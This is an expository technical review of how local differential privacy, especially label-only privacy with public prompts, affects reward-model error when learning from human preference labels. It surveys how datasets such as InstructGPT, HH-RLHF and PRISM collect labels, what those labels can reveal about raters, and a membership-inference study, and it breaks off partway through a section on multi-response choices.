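# Do public prompts make private preference labels cheaper to learn from? Error rates for reward models under local differential privacy

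## Preference labels, reward models and local differential privacy

A reward model scores an AI system's responses to prompts. Developers of large language models fit it to people's judgments of which of two responses is better, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The judgments come from raters, who may be paid annotators or ordinary users, and a judgment can reveal something about the person who made it. Local differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much it can reveal. Each rater randomizes their answer before sending it, so nobody else, including the developer, can be certain of the true answer. Because of this randomization, the developer needs more raters to reach the same accuracy.

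How much privacy increases a reward model's error depends on what has to stay hidden. A rater's answer concerns some text, which the developer often supplied and already knows. Hiding only the answer should increase the error less than hiding both the answer and the text. Statistical theory can quantify the difference once the terms are defined precisely.

### From one comparison to a regression problem

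A preference label is a single bit that records which of two responses a rater prefers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who wants to know how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response recommends a polite apology with an explanation and a new deadline. The other recommends saying that you were busy and leaving the professor to deal with it. The rater picks the polite one.

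Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, write a preference record as a prompt s, two responses a₀ and a₁, and a label y, which is 1 if the rater prefers a₁ and 0 if the rater prefers a₀. The text must be converted to numbers before it can be analysed statistically. One way is to remove the last layer of a pre-trained language model and use the vector it then outputs, called an embedding, to represent a prompt and its response. Let x be the vector of d numbers that represents the whole item, meaning the prompt with both responses.

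The usual link between x and y is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 and long familiar from the ranking of sports teams. It assigns each response a reward r and makes the choice depend on the difference:

P(y = 1 given x) = σ(r(s, a₁) − r(s, a₀)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 1/2, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the scale. A developer fits a reward model by choosing the parameters that make the observed choices most likely, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as "logistic regression on reward differences".

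Bradley–Terry's logistic curve can be derived from assumptions about raters' errors. Suppose a rater perceives each reward with some random error and picks whichever response seems better. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as Zeng and colleagues show. Normally distributed errors lead instead to the older Thurstone model, whose curve has a very similar shape.

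In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) treat each rater's answer to a given item as fixed, so chance enters only through the draw of the rater. A probability of 0.7 then means that 70 percent of raters would choose the second response. The formula is the same as if each rater's answer were random, but the label is now a fact about the person, which is why it might need protecting. There is some evidence that judgments reveal such facts. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) reports that annotators' age, politics and education significantly predicted whether they judged something unfair. Those annotators were judging fairness, not choosing between two chatbot responses, and a statistically significant effect can still be small. A single label therefore probably reveals little on most items, though it could reveal a good deal on a prompt about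 abortion or a medical condition.

Most of the theory needs less than Bradley–Terry. Define the preference probability

η(x) = P(y = 1 given x).

Because y is either 0 or 1, η(x) is the average label among raters who see item x. Learning from choices is therefore a regression problem, in which we use pairs (x, y) to estimate the mean of y at each x. If Bradley–Terry holds, log(η/(1 − η)) is the reward difference. If it fails, for example because raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, we can still estimate η, but no single reward function explains it. In both cases, η depends on the pool of raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the related point that pooling different people's comparisons does not produce a neutral "human preference", since the result depends on who took part and how the developer sampled them.

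### Local differential privacy, with and without the item

Under local differential privacy each rater passes the data through a randomizer and sends only its output, the report Z. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*, define the guarantee by a bound on a likelihood ratio. For any two values v and v′ that the rater's data might take, and any set S of possible reports,

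P(Z ∈ S given v) ≤ e^ε · P(Z ∈ S given v′).

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0 the report has the same distribution whatever the data, so it is perfectly private but useless because it reveals nothing about the data. At ε = 1 no report is more than 2.72 times as likely under one value as under another. By Bayes' rule, an observer who first thought two answers equally likely can then be at most 73 percent sure of either. At ε = 3 the limit rises to 95 percent, so the protection is weak.

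Duchi and colleagues describe local differential privacy as a kind of plausible deniability and trace it to the statistician Stanley Warner, who wanted to stop survey respondents from evading embarrassing questions. Under his method, randomized response, each person gives the true answer with a known probability and the opposite answer otherwise.

The definition does not specify what v contains. If v contains both the item and the label, the result is full LDP, which Györfi and Kroll (2022) use in *On rate optimal private regression under local differential privacy*. If the item is public and v contains only the label, the result is label LDP, which Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025) study in *On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy*.

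| | Full LDP | Label LDP |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | P(Z ∈ S given x, y) ≤ e^ε · P(Z ∈ S given x′, y′) | P(Z ∈ S given x, y) ≤ e^ε · P(Z ∈ S given x, y′) |
| Must hold for | all x, x′, y, y′ | all x, y, y′ |
| The collector has | Z | x and Z |

The two conditions differ only in that full LDP also lets x vary. Under full LDP, a rater who saw a question about tax returns and one who saw a question about chemotherapy must send reports with nearly the same distribution. Label LDP requires this only of raters who saw the same item and gave opposite answers.

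Setting x′ = x in the left-hand condition gives the right-hand one. Every randomizer that satisfies full LDP therefore satisfies label LDP at the same ε, so the best method under label LDP is at least as accurate as the best under full LDP. For the same reason, label LDP protects less at the same ε. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives an example of a prompt from a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who has early-onset Parkinson's disease and is considering a change of medication. Hiding only which response that person preferred would protect almost nothing, because the sensitive information is in the prompt.

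In some settings the item really is public. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that prompts for preference data typically come from a dataset that is already public, so only the rater's preference needs to be hidden. Apple uses a similar split outside preference learning. It writes synthetic emails and sends numerical representations of them to the devices of users who have opted in. Each device returns only a noisy signal of which email is closest to the user's recent mail, so Apple never learns which one a given device picked.

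In the central model of differential privacy, a trusted collector sees everyone's raw data and adds noise only to what it releases. The likelihood-ratio bound then applies to that release, for any two datasets that differ in one person's record.

The central model permits far less noise, but an intruder who breaks into the server can take the raw data, as NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* explains. Raters may also be unwilling, or legally unable, to hand over raw feedback, which is why Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) work in the local model in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*. The local model needs more noise, and the NIST post describes it as useful only for questions with a very strong signal, such as which emojis are most popular, and as a poor fit for machine learning in general. Whether that assessment still holds when the prompt x is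 public depends on the error rates.

### How many labels learning takes without privacy

The natural yardstick is the cost of learning η with no protection whatever. Suppose that n raters judge one item each, independently of one another, and that the collector sees every item and every true label. An estimate η̂ then has mean squared error

E[(η̂(X) − η(X))²],

where the average runs over the data and over a fresh item X. This quantity has a direct use. Anyone who predicts labels with η̂ makes some errors that nobody could avoid, because raters shown the same item disagree. Györfi and Kroll show that the squared prediction error is the sum of that unavoidable part and the mean squared error above.

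A method can look good by luck on one particular η, so statisticians judge methods by their largest error over a class of functions to which η might belong. The minimax risk is the smallest such error that any method achieves. With privacy, Duchi and colleagues also take the minimum over all randomizers that satisfy the ε condition. A lower bound on the private minimax risk therefore applies to every possible scheme that satisfies this condition.

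The class has to exclude something. If η could jump arbitrarily from one item to the next, labels on a thousand items would reveal nothing about the thousand-and-first. The standard restriction is Hölder smoothness: for constants C and β, with β between 0 and 1,

|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ C · ‖x − x′‖^β.

Similar items must have similar preference probabilities, and β governs how similar. This assumption fits the Bradley–Terry model reasonably well. The slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4, so if the reward is Hölder smooth in the embedding, η is too, with the same β.

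Suppose x is a single number between 0 and 1 that records how much longer the second response is than the first. The graph of η is then a curve over that interval, which might rise while raters reward detail and fall as they lose patience. The data are n points at height 0 or 1, and the curve lies between those heights. If β = 1, the curve's slope is at most C, so changing x by 0.01 changes η by at most 0.01 · C. If β = 1/2, the same change in x can change η by as much as 0.1 · C, ten times as much. A smaller β allows a more jagged curve, which is harder to learn.

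The simplest estimator divides the interval into bins of width h and averages the labels in each bin. In d dimensions the bins are cubes of side h, and the estimate of η at any point in a cube is the average label in that cube. This estimate has two sources of error.

The first is bias, which arises because the estimate averages the labels of different items in the same cell. Any two items in a cell lie within √d · h of each other, so averaging shifts the estimate by at most a constant times h^β, and the squared bias is at most of order h^(2β).

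The second is variance. If the items spread evenly over the unit cube, a cell of volume h^d catches about n·h^d of them. The variance of a single 0-or-1 label is at most 1/4, so the average of n·h^d labels has variance of order 1/(n·h^d). Together,

mean squared error ≲ h^(2β) + 1/(n·h^d),

where ≲ means "at most a constant times". Wide cells inflate the first term, narrow cells the second. The best compromise makes them equal: h^(2β+d) = 1/n, or h = n^(−1/(2β+d)). Putting this back in gives

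mean squared error ≈ n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

For n = 1,000, d = 1 and β = 1, the rule gives h = 0.1, so there are ten bins with about a hundred labels each. The average in each bin has a standard error of at most 0.05, and the squared error is on the order of 0.01.

No method improves on this rate. A hard case is an η that equals 1/2 except for a small bump in each cell, up or down, as tall as the smoothness condition allows, which is about h^β. Learning η then requires finding the direction of each bump. At the h chosen above, a bump's height is about the same as the chance error in the average of the cell's n·h^d labels, so any method gets a substantial fraction of the directions wrong, and each mistake produces a squared error of about h^(2β) in that cell. Stone, in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, established the optimal rate for regression in general. Yang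 (1999), in *Minimax Nonparametric Classification*, treated the case here, the conditional probability of a binary label, and found that the richness of the function class sets the rate just as in ordinary regression.

Similar exponents appear in theory for neural reward models. Sun and colleagues treat reward modeling as nonparametric logistic regression on embeddings. Their error bound, which uses a different measure of error, has the exponent 2β/(2β+d) up to logarithmic factors when their regularity constant equals 1. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the reward lost by acting on a fitted model's top choice. Their rate is also slower for larger d and faster for larger β.

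The dimension d is the main reason the error falls slowly. With β = 1, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as many labels when d = 1, 4 times as many when d = 2, and 64 times as many when d = 10. Embeddings from large language models commonly have thousands of coordinates, and at that size, according to the formula, adding labels yields almost no improvement. The formula is informative only if preferences vary along a few directions, or if a much stronger assumption, such as a reward that is linear in the embedding, replaces smoothness. Comparing full and label LDP in this setting is still worthwhile because smoothness is such a weak assumption about what raters like.

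Inverting this rate shows that, without privacy, a developer needs on the order of τ^(−(2β+d)/(2β)) raters to reach a mean squared error of τ. For a fixed privacy budget ε, let N_full be the number of raters the best method needs to guarantee the same error under full LDP, and let N_label be the number the best method needs when x is public and only y passes through the randomizer. Zhao and colleagues ask how much accuracy one can gain, at most, by protecting only the labels. The corresponding question about raters is how large N_full/N_label is, and whether that ratio stays fixed or grows as τ shrinks.

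## How preference labels are collected, and which parts are public

Label LDP assumes that the item is public. Chowdhury and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of InstructGPT, a family of language models that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. In their account, the developer samples prompts from a pre-collected dataset, generates two responses to each with a language model, and then asks a person to choose between them. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, make the same assumption, citing Chowdhury and colleagues. But Chowdhury and colleagues call the data "public (or pre-collected)", and pre-collected data may not be public, since a company can collect prompts years in advance and never show them to anyone outside.

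### Three meanings of "public prompt"

In the weakest sense of "public prompts", the collector knows the distribution of the prompts. For example, a developer might announce that its prompts are English-language requests for medical advice and publish a large sample of such requests. The collector then knows what raters tend to see, but not what any particular rater saw.

In a stronger sense, "public" means that the collector knows the pool of items. Suppose anyone can read a list of 1,000 items, and each rater judges one drawn at random without telling anyone which. An observer then has a 1-in-1,000 chance of guessing a given rater's item.

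In the strongest sense of "public", the collector knows the pairing and can match each rater's report to the item that rater judged. Label LDP, as defined above, needs the pairing. The binned estimator averages the labels of similar items, so it can't be computed without knowing which label belongs to which item. How much a known pool or distribution helps without the pairing is a separate statistical question.

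Knowing the pairing reduces the developer's error, whether or not the pairing is published. A developer that writes its own prompts and keeps them in a private database knows every pairing. It doesn't need the raters' names, since it can learn from a report marked "item 52". In practice it often has the names anyway, because it pays the raters or runs the accounts they log in with.

The developer can safely see the item if the developer assigned the prompt at random, because the prompt then reveals nothing about the rater. If the rater typed the prompt, it may reveal more about them than the label does.

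### Contractors who label prompts from somewhere else

The clearest example of a public prompt is in TL;DR, a summarization dataset that OpenAI used. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that each prompt is a post a Reddit user has already published. A language model writes candidate summaries of the post, and annotators only choose the summary they prefer.

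InstructGPT is a less clear case, although Chowdhury and colleagues chose it as their example. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), most of its prompts came from customers who typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. A recurring notice told these customers that OpenAI might train on their data. OpenAI kept at most 200 prompts per user ID and filtered personally identifiable information out of the training prompts. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 preference labels. The reward model's dataset had about 33,000 prompts.

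OpenAI collected this pool in advance but did not make it public. To illustrate the dataset, researchers wrote fictional sample prompts that resemble real ones. So InstructGPT does not satisfy the assumption as Chowdhury and colleagues state it.

This failure hardly matters for the contractors' privacy. OpenAI supplied the prompts and received the rankings, so it could match each ranking to its prompt, and the prompts were about the customers' lives, not the contractors'. Hiding the prompts as well as the labels would have given the contractors almost no extra protection. But some of the customers' prompts touched on controversial and sensitive topics, and label LDP doesn't protect the customers, because it covers only the person who gives the label.

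One part of the InstructGPT data doesn't fit this description, because the labelers also wrote the prompts. Customers were not yet sending many instruction-like prompts when the project began, so OpenAI asked the labelers to write some. One request was simply to come up with an arbitrary task, and the task a person chooses can reflect their work or their worries.

### Crowdworkers who write their own prompts

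In HH-RLHF, a dataset that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022, the person who compared the responses had always written the prompt. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how crowdworkers wrote a chat message on any topic, saw two responses, and chose the more helpful and honest one. The conversation continued from there, and typically produced about four comparisons. For a second part of the dataset, the workers tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful of the two. One can probably infer less about the workers' own views from these labels, because they were told which kind of response to pick.

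Anthropic's staff knew some of these workers fairly well. Roughly 20 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk produced about 80 percent of the data at the stage when the researchers chose which workers to keep, an average of about 4 percent each. The researchers invited the selected workers to a Slack channel and corresponded with them by email, partly to make sure the pay was fair. This contact was good practice, but it also means Anthropic could probably have linked many labels to a person its staff had talked to.

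Anthropic's notes on the data describe the published preference files as pairs of texts, one chosen and one rejected, with no field for the worker. A separate file of attempts to provoke harmful responses includes an arbitrary identifier for each worker and records whether the worker came from Upwork or Mechanical Turk. The identifier hides the worker's name but links everything that worker wrote in the file, so a reader could combine an employer mentioned in one conversation with an illness mentioned in another.

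*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) deliberately links preference labels to the people who gave them, because anonymous labels can't show whose preferences AI systems learn from. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each participant filled in a survey covering age, gender, ethnicity, religion, employment and marital status, and wrote a short description of their values. They then had up to about six conversations with language models. In some, they were asked to choose a topic that reflected their values, and in others, a topic on which people in their community would disagree.

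PRISM's participants used a slider to score each response from 1 to 100. Comparing two scores gives a preference label. The release contains the prompts, responses, scores and survey profiles, linked by a pseudonymous user ID. Anyone who downloads it can see what a participant asked, which response they liked better, and what they said about their religion.

Kirk and colleagues describe the conversations as highly personal, with views on abortion, religion and immigration as well as discussions of workplace disputes and intimate relationships. They obtained informed consent, checked the text for personal information, let participants withdraw their data, and prohibited attempts to identify anyone, but they conclude that a risk of deanonymization remains.

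Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 530 of the original participants again for a follow-up, *PRISM-X*, and obtained their consent to link the new data to the old. Participants compared four models in conversations on the earlier kinds of topic and on a new one, their emotional wellbeing. The resulting dataset has about 8,500 conversations and more than 67,000 judgments, linked to the original profiles. It is valuable for studying how preferences change, but each new conversation also gives a stranger more information that could help identify the participant.

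### Voting sites and ordinary chatbot users

Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, is a public website where a visitor types a prompt, receives responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The votes rank the models on a leaderboard. LMSYS, the academic group that launched the site in 2023, released about 33,000 of the conversations that year, each with both responses, the vote, a timestamp and an anonymized user ID. Visitors did not need an account, and the site warned them not to enter private information. LMSYS reported that the votes came from about 13,000 IP addresses, so the operator could often tell which votes came from the same connection.

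Chatbot companies also ask ordinary users for comparisons. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows two responses to a message and asks the user which is better. The user may have come for help with a divorce or a tax problem, and the company may hold their name, email address and payment details. The company can link the choice to the prompt and responses because all three are logged in one conversation, but the prompt is not public outside the company.

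Cho and Sun argue that protecting only the label suits an annotator, while an end user needs protection for the prompt, both responses and the label together. The distinction is sound, but a person's job title doesn't reliably show which protection they need. Anthropic's crowdworkers were paid annotators who typed their own prompts, so their privacy needs resemble those of end users.

| Collection | Who writes the prompt | What outsiders can get | Rater identifiers released | Differential privacy |
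|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Mostly customers; some by labelers | Fictional sample prompts and summary statistics | No | None reported |
| HH-RLHF (2022) | The crowdworker | Conversations with chosen and rejected responses | Not in the preference files; arbitrary ID in the red-team file | None reported |
| PRISM (2024) | The participant | Prompts, responses, scores and survey profiles | Pseudonymous ID | None reported |
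| PRISM-X (2026) | The participant | New conversations and judgments | Linked to the PRISM profile | None reported |
| Chatbot Arena (2023 release) | The visitor | Prompts, responses and votes | Anonymized ID | None reported |
| Comparisons in ordinary chatbots | The user | Usually nothing | No | None known |

These collections protect raters with pseudonyms, filters for personal information, consent forms and terms of use. These safeguards make it less likely that a stranger will identify a rater, but anyone who does can read the rater's true label. With differential privacy, that person would still be unsure of the true label.

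Of the datasets discussed so far, only TL;DR fully satisfies the assumption of a pre-collected public set. Any new project that assigns prompts from a published list to raters at random would also satisfy it. HH-RLHF can serve as such a list. The people who wrote its prompts may have revealed something about themselves, but new raters would contribute only their labels, since they didn't write the prompts.

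PRISM shows that publishing prompts does not make it sufficient to protect only the labels. Its prompts are public, and each is linked to a participant's pseudonym. A developer could learn from this data under label LDP and get the full reduction in error that public prompts allow. Participants would gain little privacy, however, because the prompt next to the randomized label might already state their view on abortion. Jiang and colleagues accept that protecting the preference alone is insufficient when the prompts or responses are sensitive. Yet they count dialogue benchmarks among the cases where only the preference needs protection, which is hard to accept when the raters wrote part of the dialogue themselves.

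### What a label can reveal

Even if the prompt comes from elsewhere and the rater contributes only the label, that label may reveal private information. Jiang and colleagues argue that choices on politically charged or ethically sensitive prompts may expose a rater's stance, beliefs or group membership, and could lead to harassment or discrimination at work. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, investment advisers compare recommendations written by a language model, and their choices could reveal their strategies, appetite for risk and financial goals. Similarly, if one response recommends continuing a drug and the other recommends stopping it because of a side effect, a patient's choice may reflect their own experience of the drug.

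An observer learns more about a rater from a preference label when groups of raters answer more differently. Suppose 70 percent of one party's supporters prefer the first response to a prompt about immigration, compared with 30 percent of the other party's. An observer who starts with even odds on the rater's party, and then sees the rater choose the first response, should raise the probability of the first party to 70 percent. If five such items divide the parties equally sharply, and answers within each party are independent of one another, five choices that all favor the first party multiply its odds by (7/3)^5, or about 69, which makes the observer almost 99 percent sure of the rater's party.

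PRISM-X provides some indirect evidence of how much real labels reveal about the people who gave them. It compared a model trained on everybody's pooled preferences with one that also learned a separate set of numbers for each participant, intended to capture that person's tastes. In blind tests with the participants, the personalized model did only slightly better. If the labels had revealed a lot about each person, one might have expected a larger gain. However, the experiment measured how much people liked the responses, and a label can reveal someone's religion without helping a chatbot write responses they prefer.

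Labels also reveal more when combined with other records. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field from a statistical perspective, lists annotator metadata, preference data and user interactions as sensitive material that the method relies on. A rater's country, age and working hours narrow down who gave the label.

### Evidence of leaks and harm

An attacker might try to recover preference data from the trained model itself. The best-studied method is membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, applied it to comparisons. Their attacker already has a prompt x, a preferred response a and a rejected response b, and can also query both the trained model π and a reference model π_ref from before the preference training. The attacker computes

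Δ = π(a given x)/π_ref(a given x) − π(b given x)/π_ref(b given x).

The first ratio measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response, and the second measures this for the rejected one. A large Δ suggests that the model trained on this comparison, because training on a comparison pushes the two ratios apart.

Feng and colleagues tested language models that had learned from preferences through either proximal policy optimization (PPO), which used a reward model, or direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons without one. They scored the attack by the probability that it gives a higher Δ to a random training comparison than to a random comparison from outside the training set, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

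On questions and answers from Stack Exchange, the attack on Mistral-7B scored 0.93 after DPO and 0.52 after PPO. On IMDB film reviews, the scores were 0.56 and 0.51. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to task difficulty. Preferring positive reviews is so easy that the model learned the general rule almost at once, and individual training examples then had little effect on it.

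The PPO result is mildly reassuring for reward models, since the reward model stands between the labels and the language model that users see. But the attack targeted only the final language model. Someone who obtained the reward model might have more success, and the developer doesn't need an attack because it already has the raw labels.

The experiment tested only whether a comparison was in the training data, not who made it or which way an unknown label went. A rater would have more to fear from the adversary that Jiang and colleagues define, who knows the prompt and both responses, sees the trained model and its intermediate versions, and tries to infer the preference. The adversary could guess that preference from the sign of Δ, but a model that has learned what most people like would produce the same sign without having seen the rater's label. The data also contained no confidential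 judgments, since the Stack Exchange labels came from vote counts and the IMDB labels favored whichever text was more positive. Feng and colleagues therefore showed that comparisons can leave a detectable trace in a model, which is a necessary step toward harming a rater, but they did not show that a rater could be harmed.

Ordinary security failures have exposed labelers more directly. Chowdhury and colleagues mention reports of breaches of labelers' privacy since the arrival of ChatGPT, without describing any. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI, which had supplied some of InstructGPT's contractors, kept project files in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some of the files listed contractors' private email addresses and noted which contractors the company suspected of cheating.

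The exposed details concerned the contractors' identities and performance, not their answers to sensitive prompts. Jiang and colleagues warn that a leaked label could lead to harassment or job discrimination, which is plausible, but they cite no rater who has suffered either. The Scale AI case does show that carelessness can expose files about raters, and preference labels are stored in similar files.

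## Randomizing a single preference label

A leaked file does much less harm if the raters' true answers were never in it. Randomized response, Warner's old survey method, makes this possible for a single preference label. Suppose the item is public and each rater gives one label.

### From the true answer to the report

The rater chooses a response, which fixes the label y. Software on the rater's device then draws a random number and sends a report Z. The report equals y with probability p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and is the opposite label otherwise. At ε = 1, p is about 0.73, so roughly 27 reports in 100 are false. The developer knows p but cannot tell which reports are false.

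The proof that this satisfies label LDP takes one line. A report of 1 has probability p if the true label is 1 and 1 − p if it is 0, and the ratio of the two is

p/(1 − p) = e^ε.

By symmetry, the same holds for a report of 0. The ratio therefore never exceeds e^ε, and any larger p would break the guarantee.

Flipping pulls the share of 1s toward one half. If the preference probability is η, the share of reports equal to 1 is

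q = ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p) = 1/2 + t·(η − 1/2), where t = 2p − 1 = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2).

The hyperbolic tangent t is 0 when ε = 0 and approaches 1 as ε grows. At ε = 1, t is about 0.46, so a true preference probability of 0.9 becomes 0.685 after randomization.

Since the developer knows t, it can undo the shrinkage. Xu, Sun and Cheng (2024), in *Rate-Optimal Rank Aggregation with Private Pairwise Rankings*, replace each report by

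ỹ = ((e^ε + 1)·Z − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

At ε = 1, a report of 1 then counts as 1.58 and a report of 0 as −0.58. Neither number is a valid label, but the average is correct: 0.685 × 1.58 − 0.315 × 0.58 = 0.90. The average of a few corrected labels can fall below 0 or above 1. The developer can then move it to whichever of the two is closer, which never increases the error.

The correction matters for reward models because flipped labels no longer follow the Bradley–Terry model, even if the true ones do. In an example from Xu and colleagues, three responses have rewards that rise in steps of log 2, and each label flips with probability 1/3. The better of two neighboring responses then wins 5/9 of the time, or with odds of 5 to 4. Under Bradley–Terry, the best response should therefore beat the worst with odds of 25 to 16, but the actual odds are 3 to 2. A reward model fitted directly to these reports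 would be wrong no matter how many reports it was fitted to, so Chowdhury and colleagues build a correction into the loss function of their linear reward model.

### How many more labels the developer needs

The corrected label takes two values that lie 1/t apart, so its variance is q(1 − q)/t². Substituting for q gives

variance = 1/(4t²) − (η − 1/2)² = η(1 − η) + e^ε/(e^ε − 1)².

In the last expression, η(1 − η) is the variance of an unprotected label. The rest is the variance added by the flipping, which doesn't depend on the raters' preferences.

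When raters split evenly, η = 1/2 and a protected label has variance 1/(4t²), compared with 1/4 for an unprotected label. An average of n protected labels is therefore exactly as accurate as an average of n·tanh²(ε/2) unprotected ones. The table shows how many protected labels are needed to match one unprotected label, both in this case and when 90 percent of raters agree.

| ε | Chance that a report is true | Labels needed if raters split evenly | Labels needed if 90 percent agree |
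|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 401 | 1,111 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 16.7 | 44.5 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 4.7 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.08 | 1.2 |

For a bin with a hundred labels, the standard error without privacy is at most 0.05. At ε = 1 it rises to about 0.11, and the developer needs about 470 labels to bring it back to 0.05. At ε = 0.1 it is about 1, as wide as the whole range of possible answers, so the hundred labels are almost useless. At ε = 4 the standard error barely rises, but the rater gets little privacy because 98 percent of the reports are true.

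The multiplier is larger when raters agree because flipping adds noise to labels that had little. As η rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance of an unprotected label falls from 0.25 to 0.09, while the variance of a protected label at ε = 1 falls only from 1.17 to 1.01. If 99 percent of raters agree, the multiplier at ε = 1 is 94. Randomized response also makes a few real dissenters hard to detect, because even unanimous raters produce about 27 percent dissenting reports at ε = 1. Without privacy, a single dissenting label is enough to prove that the raters are not unanimous.

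The protected estimate is still slightly more accurate when raters mostly agree (η = 0.9) than when they split evenly (η = 0.5), but the developer loses most of the advantage that agreement would have given it without protection. The column for evenly split raters is the relevant one for minimax rates, because the hard cases have η close to 1/2.

Raters may also want different amounts of privacy. If 500 raters choose ε = 0.1, another 500 choose ε = 2, and their preferences on the item are evenly split, a simple average of their corrected labels is only about as precise as an average of 5 unprotected labels, because the noise from the more private half dominates. Xu and colleagues weight each label by tanh²(ε/2) for that rater's own ε, which makes the same 1,000 reports equivalent to about 291 unprotected labels. They prove that, up to a logarithmic factor, no estimator of the responses' scores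 can do better with such reports.

With this weighting, the more private half contributes only about 1 of those 291 labels. This does no harm if every rater's answers follow the same preference probabilities, as Xu and colleagues assume. But if people who want more privacy also have different tastes, the estimate mostly reflects everyone else's tastes.

### Why no other mechanism does much better

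An inequality that Duchi and colleagues proved in 2013 limits what any replacement for randomized response could achieve. It uses two measures of how far apart two distributions are. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures how quickly independent samples reveal which distribution they came from.

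Let P₁ and P₂ be two possible distributions of a rater's data, and let M₁ and M₂ be the distributions of the report that they lead to. For every mechanism that satisfies local differential privacy,

D(M₁‖M₂) + D(M₂‖M₁) ≤ min{4, e^(2ε)} · (e^ε − 1)² · TV(P₁, P₂)².

For small ε, the right-hand side is about ε²·TV². Suppose a developer wants to know whether η is 0.5 + δ/2 or 0.5 − δ/2. The total variation distance between the two cases is δ, so each report contributes a divergence of at most about ε²δ². Divergence adds up over independent reports, and telling the cases apart reliably requires a total divergence of order 1. The developer therefore needs on the order of 1/(ε²δ²) protected labels, compared with 1/δ² unprotected ones. The bound still applies if the developer adapts each rater's randomizer to earlier reports.

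For ε up to about 0.63, Duchi and colleagues conclude that n protected observations are worth at most 4ε²n unprotected ones. With randomized response, they are worth n·tanh²(ε/2), which is about ε²n/4 for small ε. Both figures then scale as ε²n, but the upper bound is about 16 times larger.

*Contraction of Locally Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Asoodeh and Zhang, 2022) later closed that gap with a sharper bound. For every ε, the divergence between the reports from any ε-private mechanism is at most ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))² times the divergence between the original data. That factor equals tanh²(ε/2), which is exactly what randomized response achieves on evenly split items. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues, 2026) presents this bound alongside the earlier one.

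*Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2014) shows more directly why the best mechanism for a binary label is so simple. For each measure of usefulness in a broad class that includes the divergence above, some optimal mechanism has no more possible reports than there are possible answers, and the probabilities of any report under two different answers are either equal or differ by a factor of exactly e^ε. A binary label therefore needs only two reports. If the probabilities were equal, the reports would reveal nothing, so each report must be e^ε times as likely under one answer as under the other, which is randomized response.

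According to *Factorization by extremal privacy mechanisms* (2025), any private mechanism combines two steps, one of which is an extremal mechanism of this kind. For a binary label, every alternative is therefore equivalent to randomized response followed by processing that never uses the true answer. This processing can discard information but not add any. In *Local Privacy and Minimax Bounds*, Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013) had already concluded that Warner's randomized response is an optimal way to survey people privately.

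Loosening the definition slightly doesn't help much either. Some versions of differential privacy let the guarantee fail with a small probability δ. *Information Contraction under (ε,δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2026) gives the factor by which total variation distance then shrinks as (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). With δ = 1/100,000 and ε = 1, this equals tanh(ε/2) to four decimal places.

### Choosing a favorite among several responses

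InstructGPT's contractors saw between four and nine responses at a time. If a rater only names a favorite among K responses, the natural extension is K-ary randomized response. The device sends the true favorite with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1), and each of the others with probability 1/(e^ε + K − 1). (A rater who ranks all K responses gives many labels at once and has to divide the privacy budget among them.)

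For this method, Chowdhury and colleagues bound the error of the estimated reward parameters by an expression that contains the factor

(e^ε + K − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

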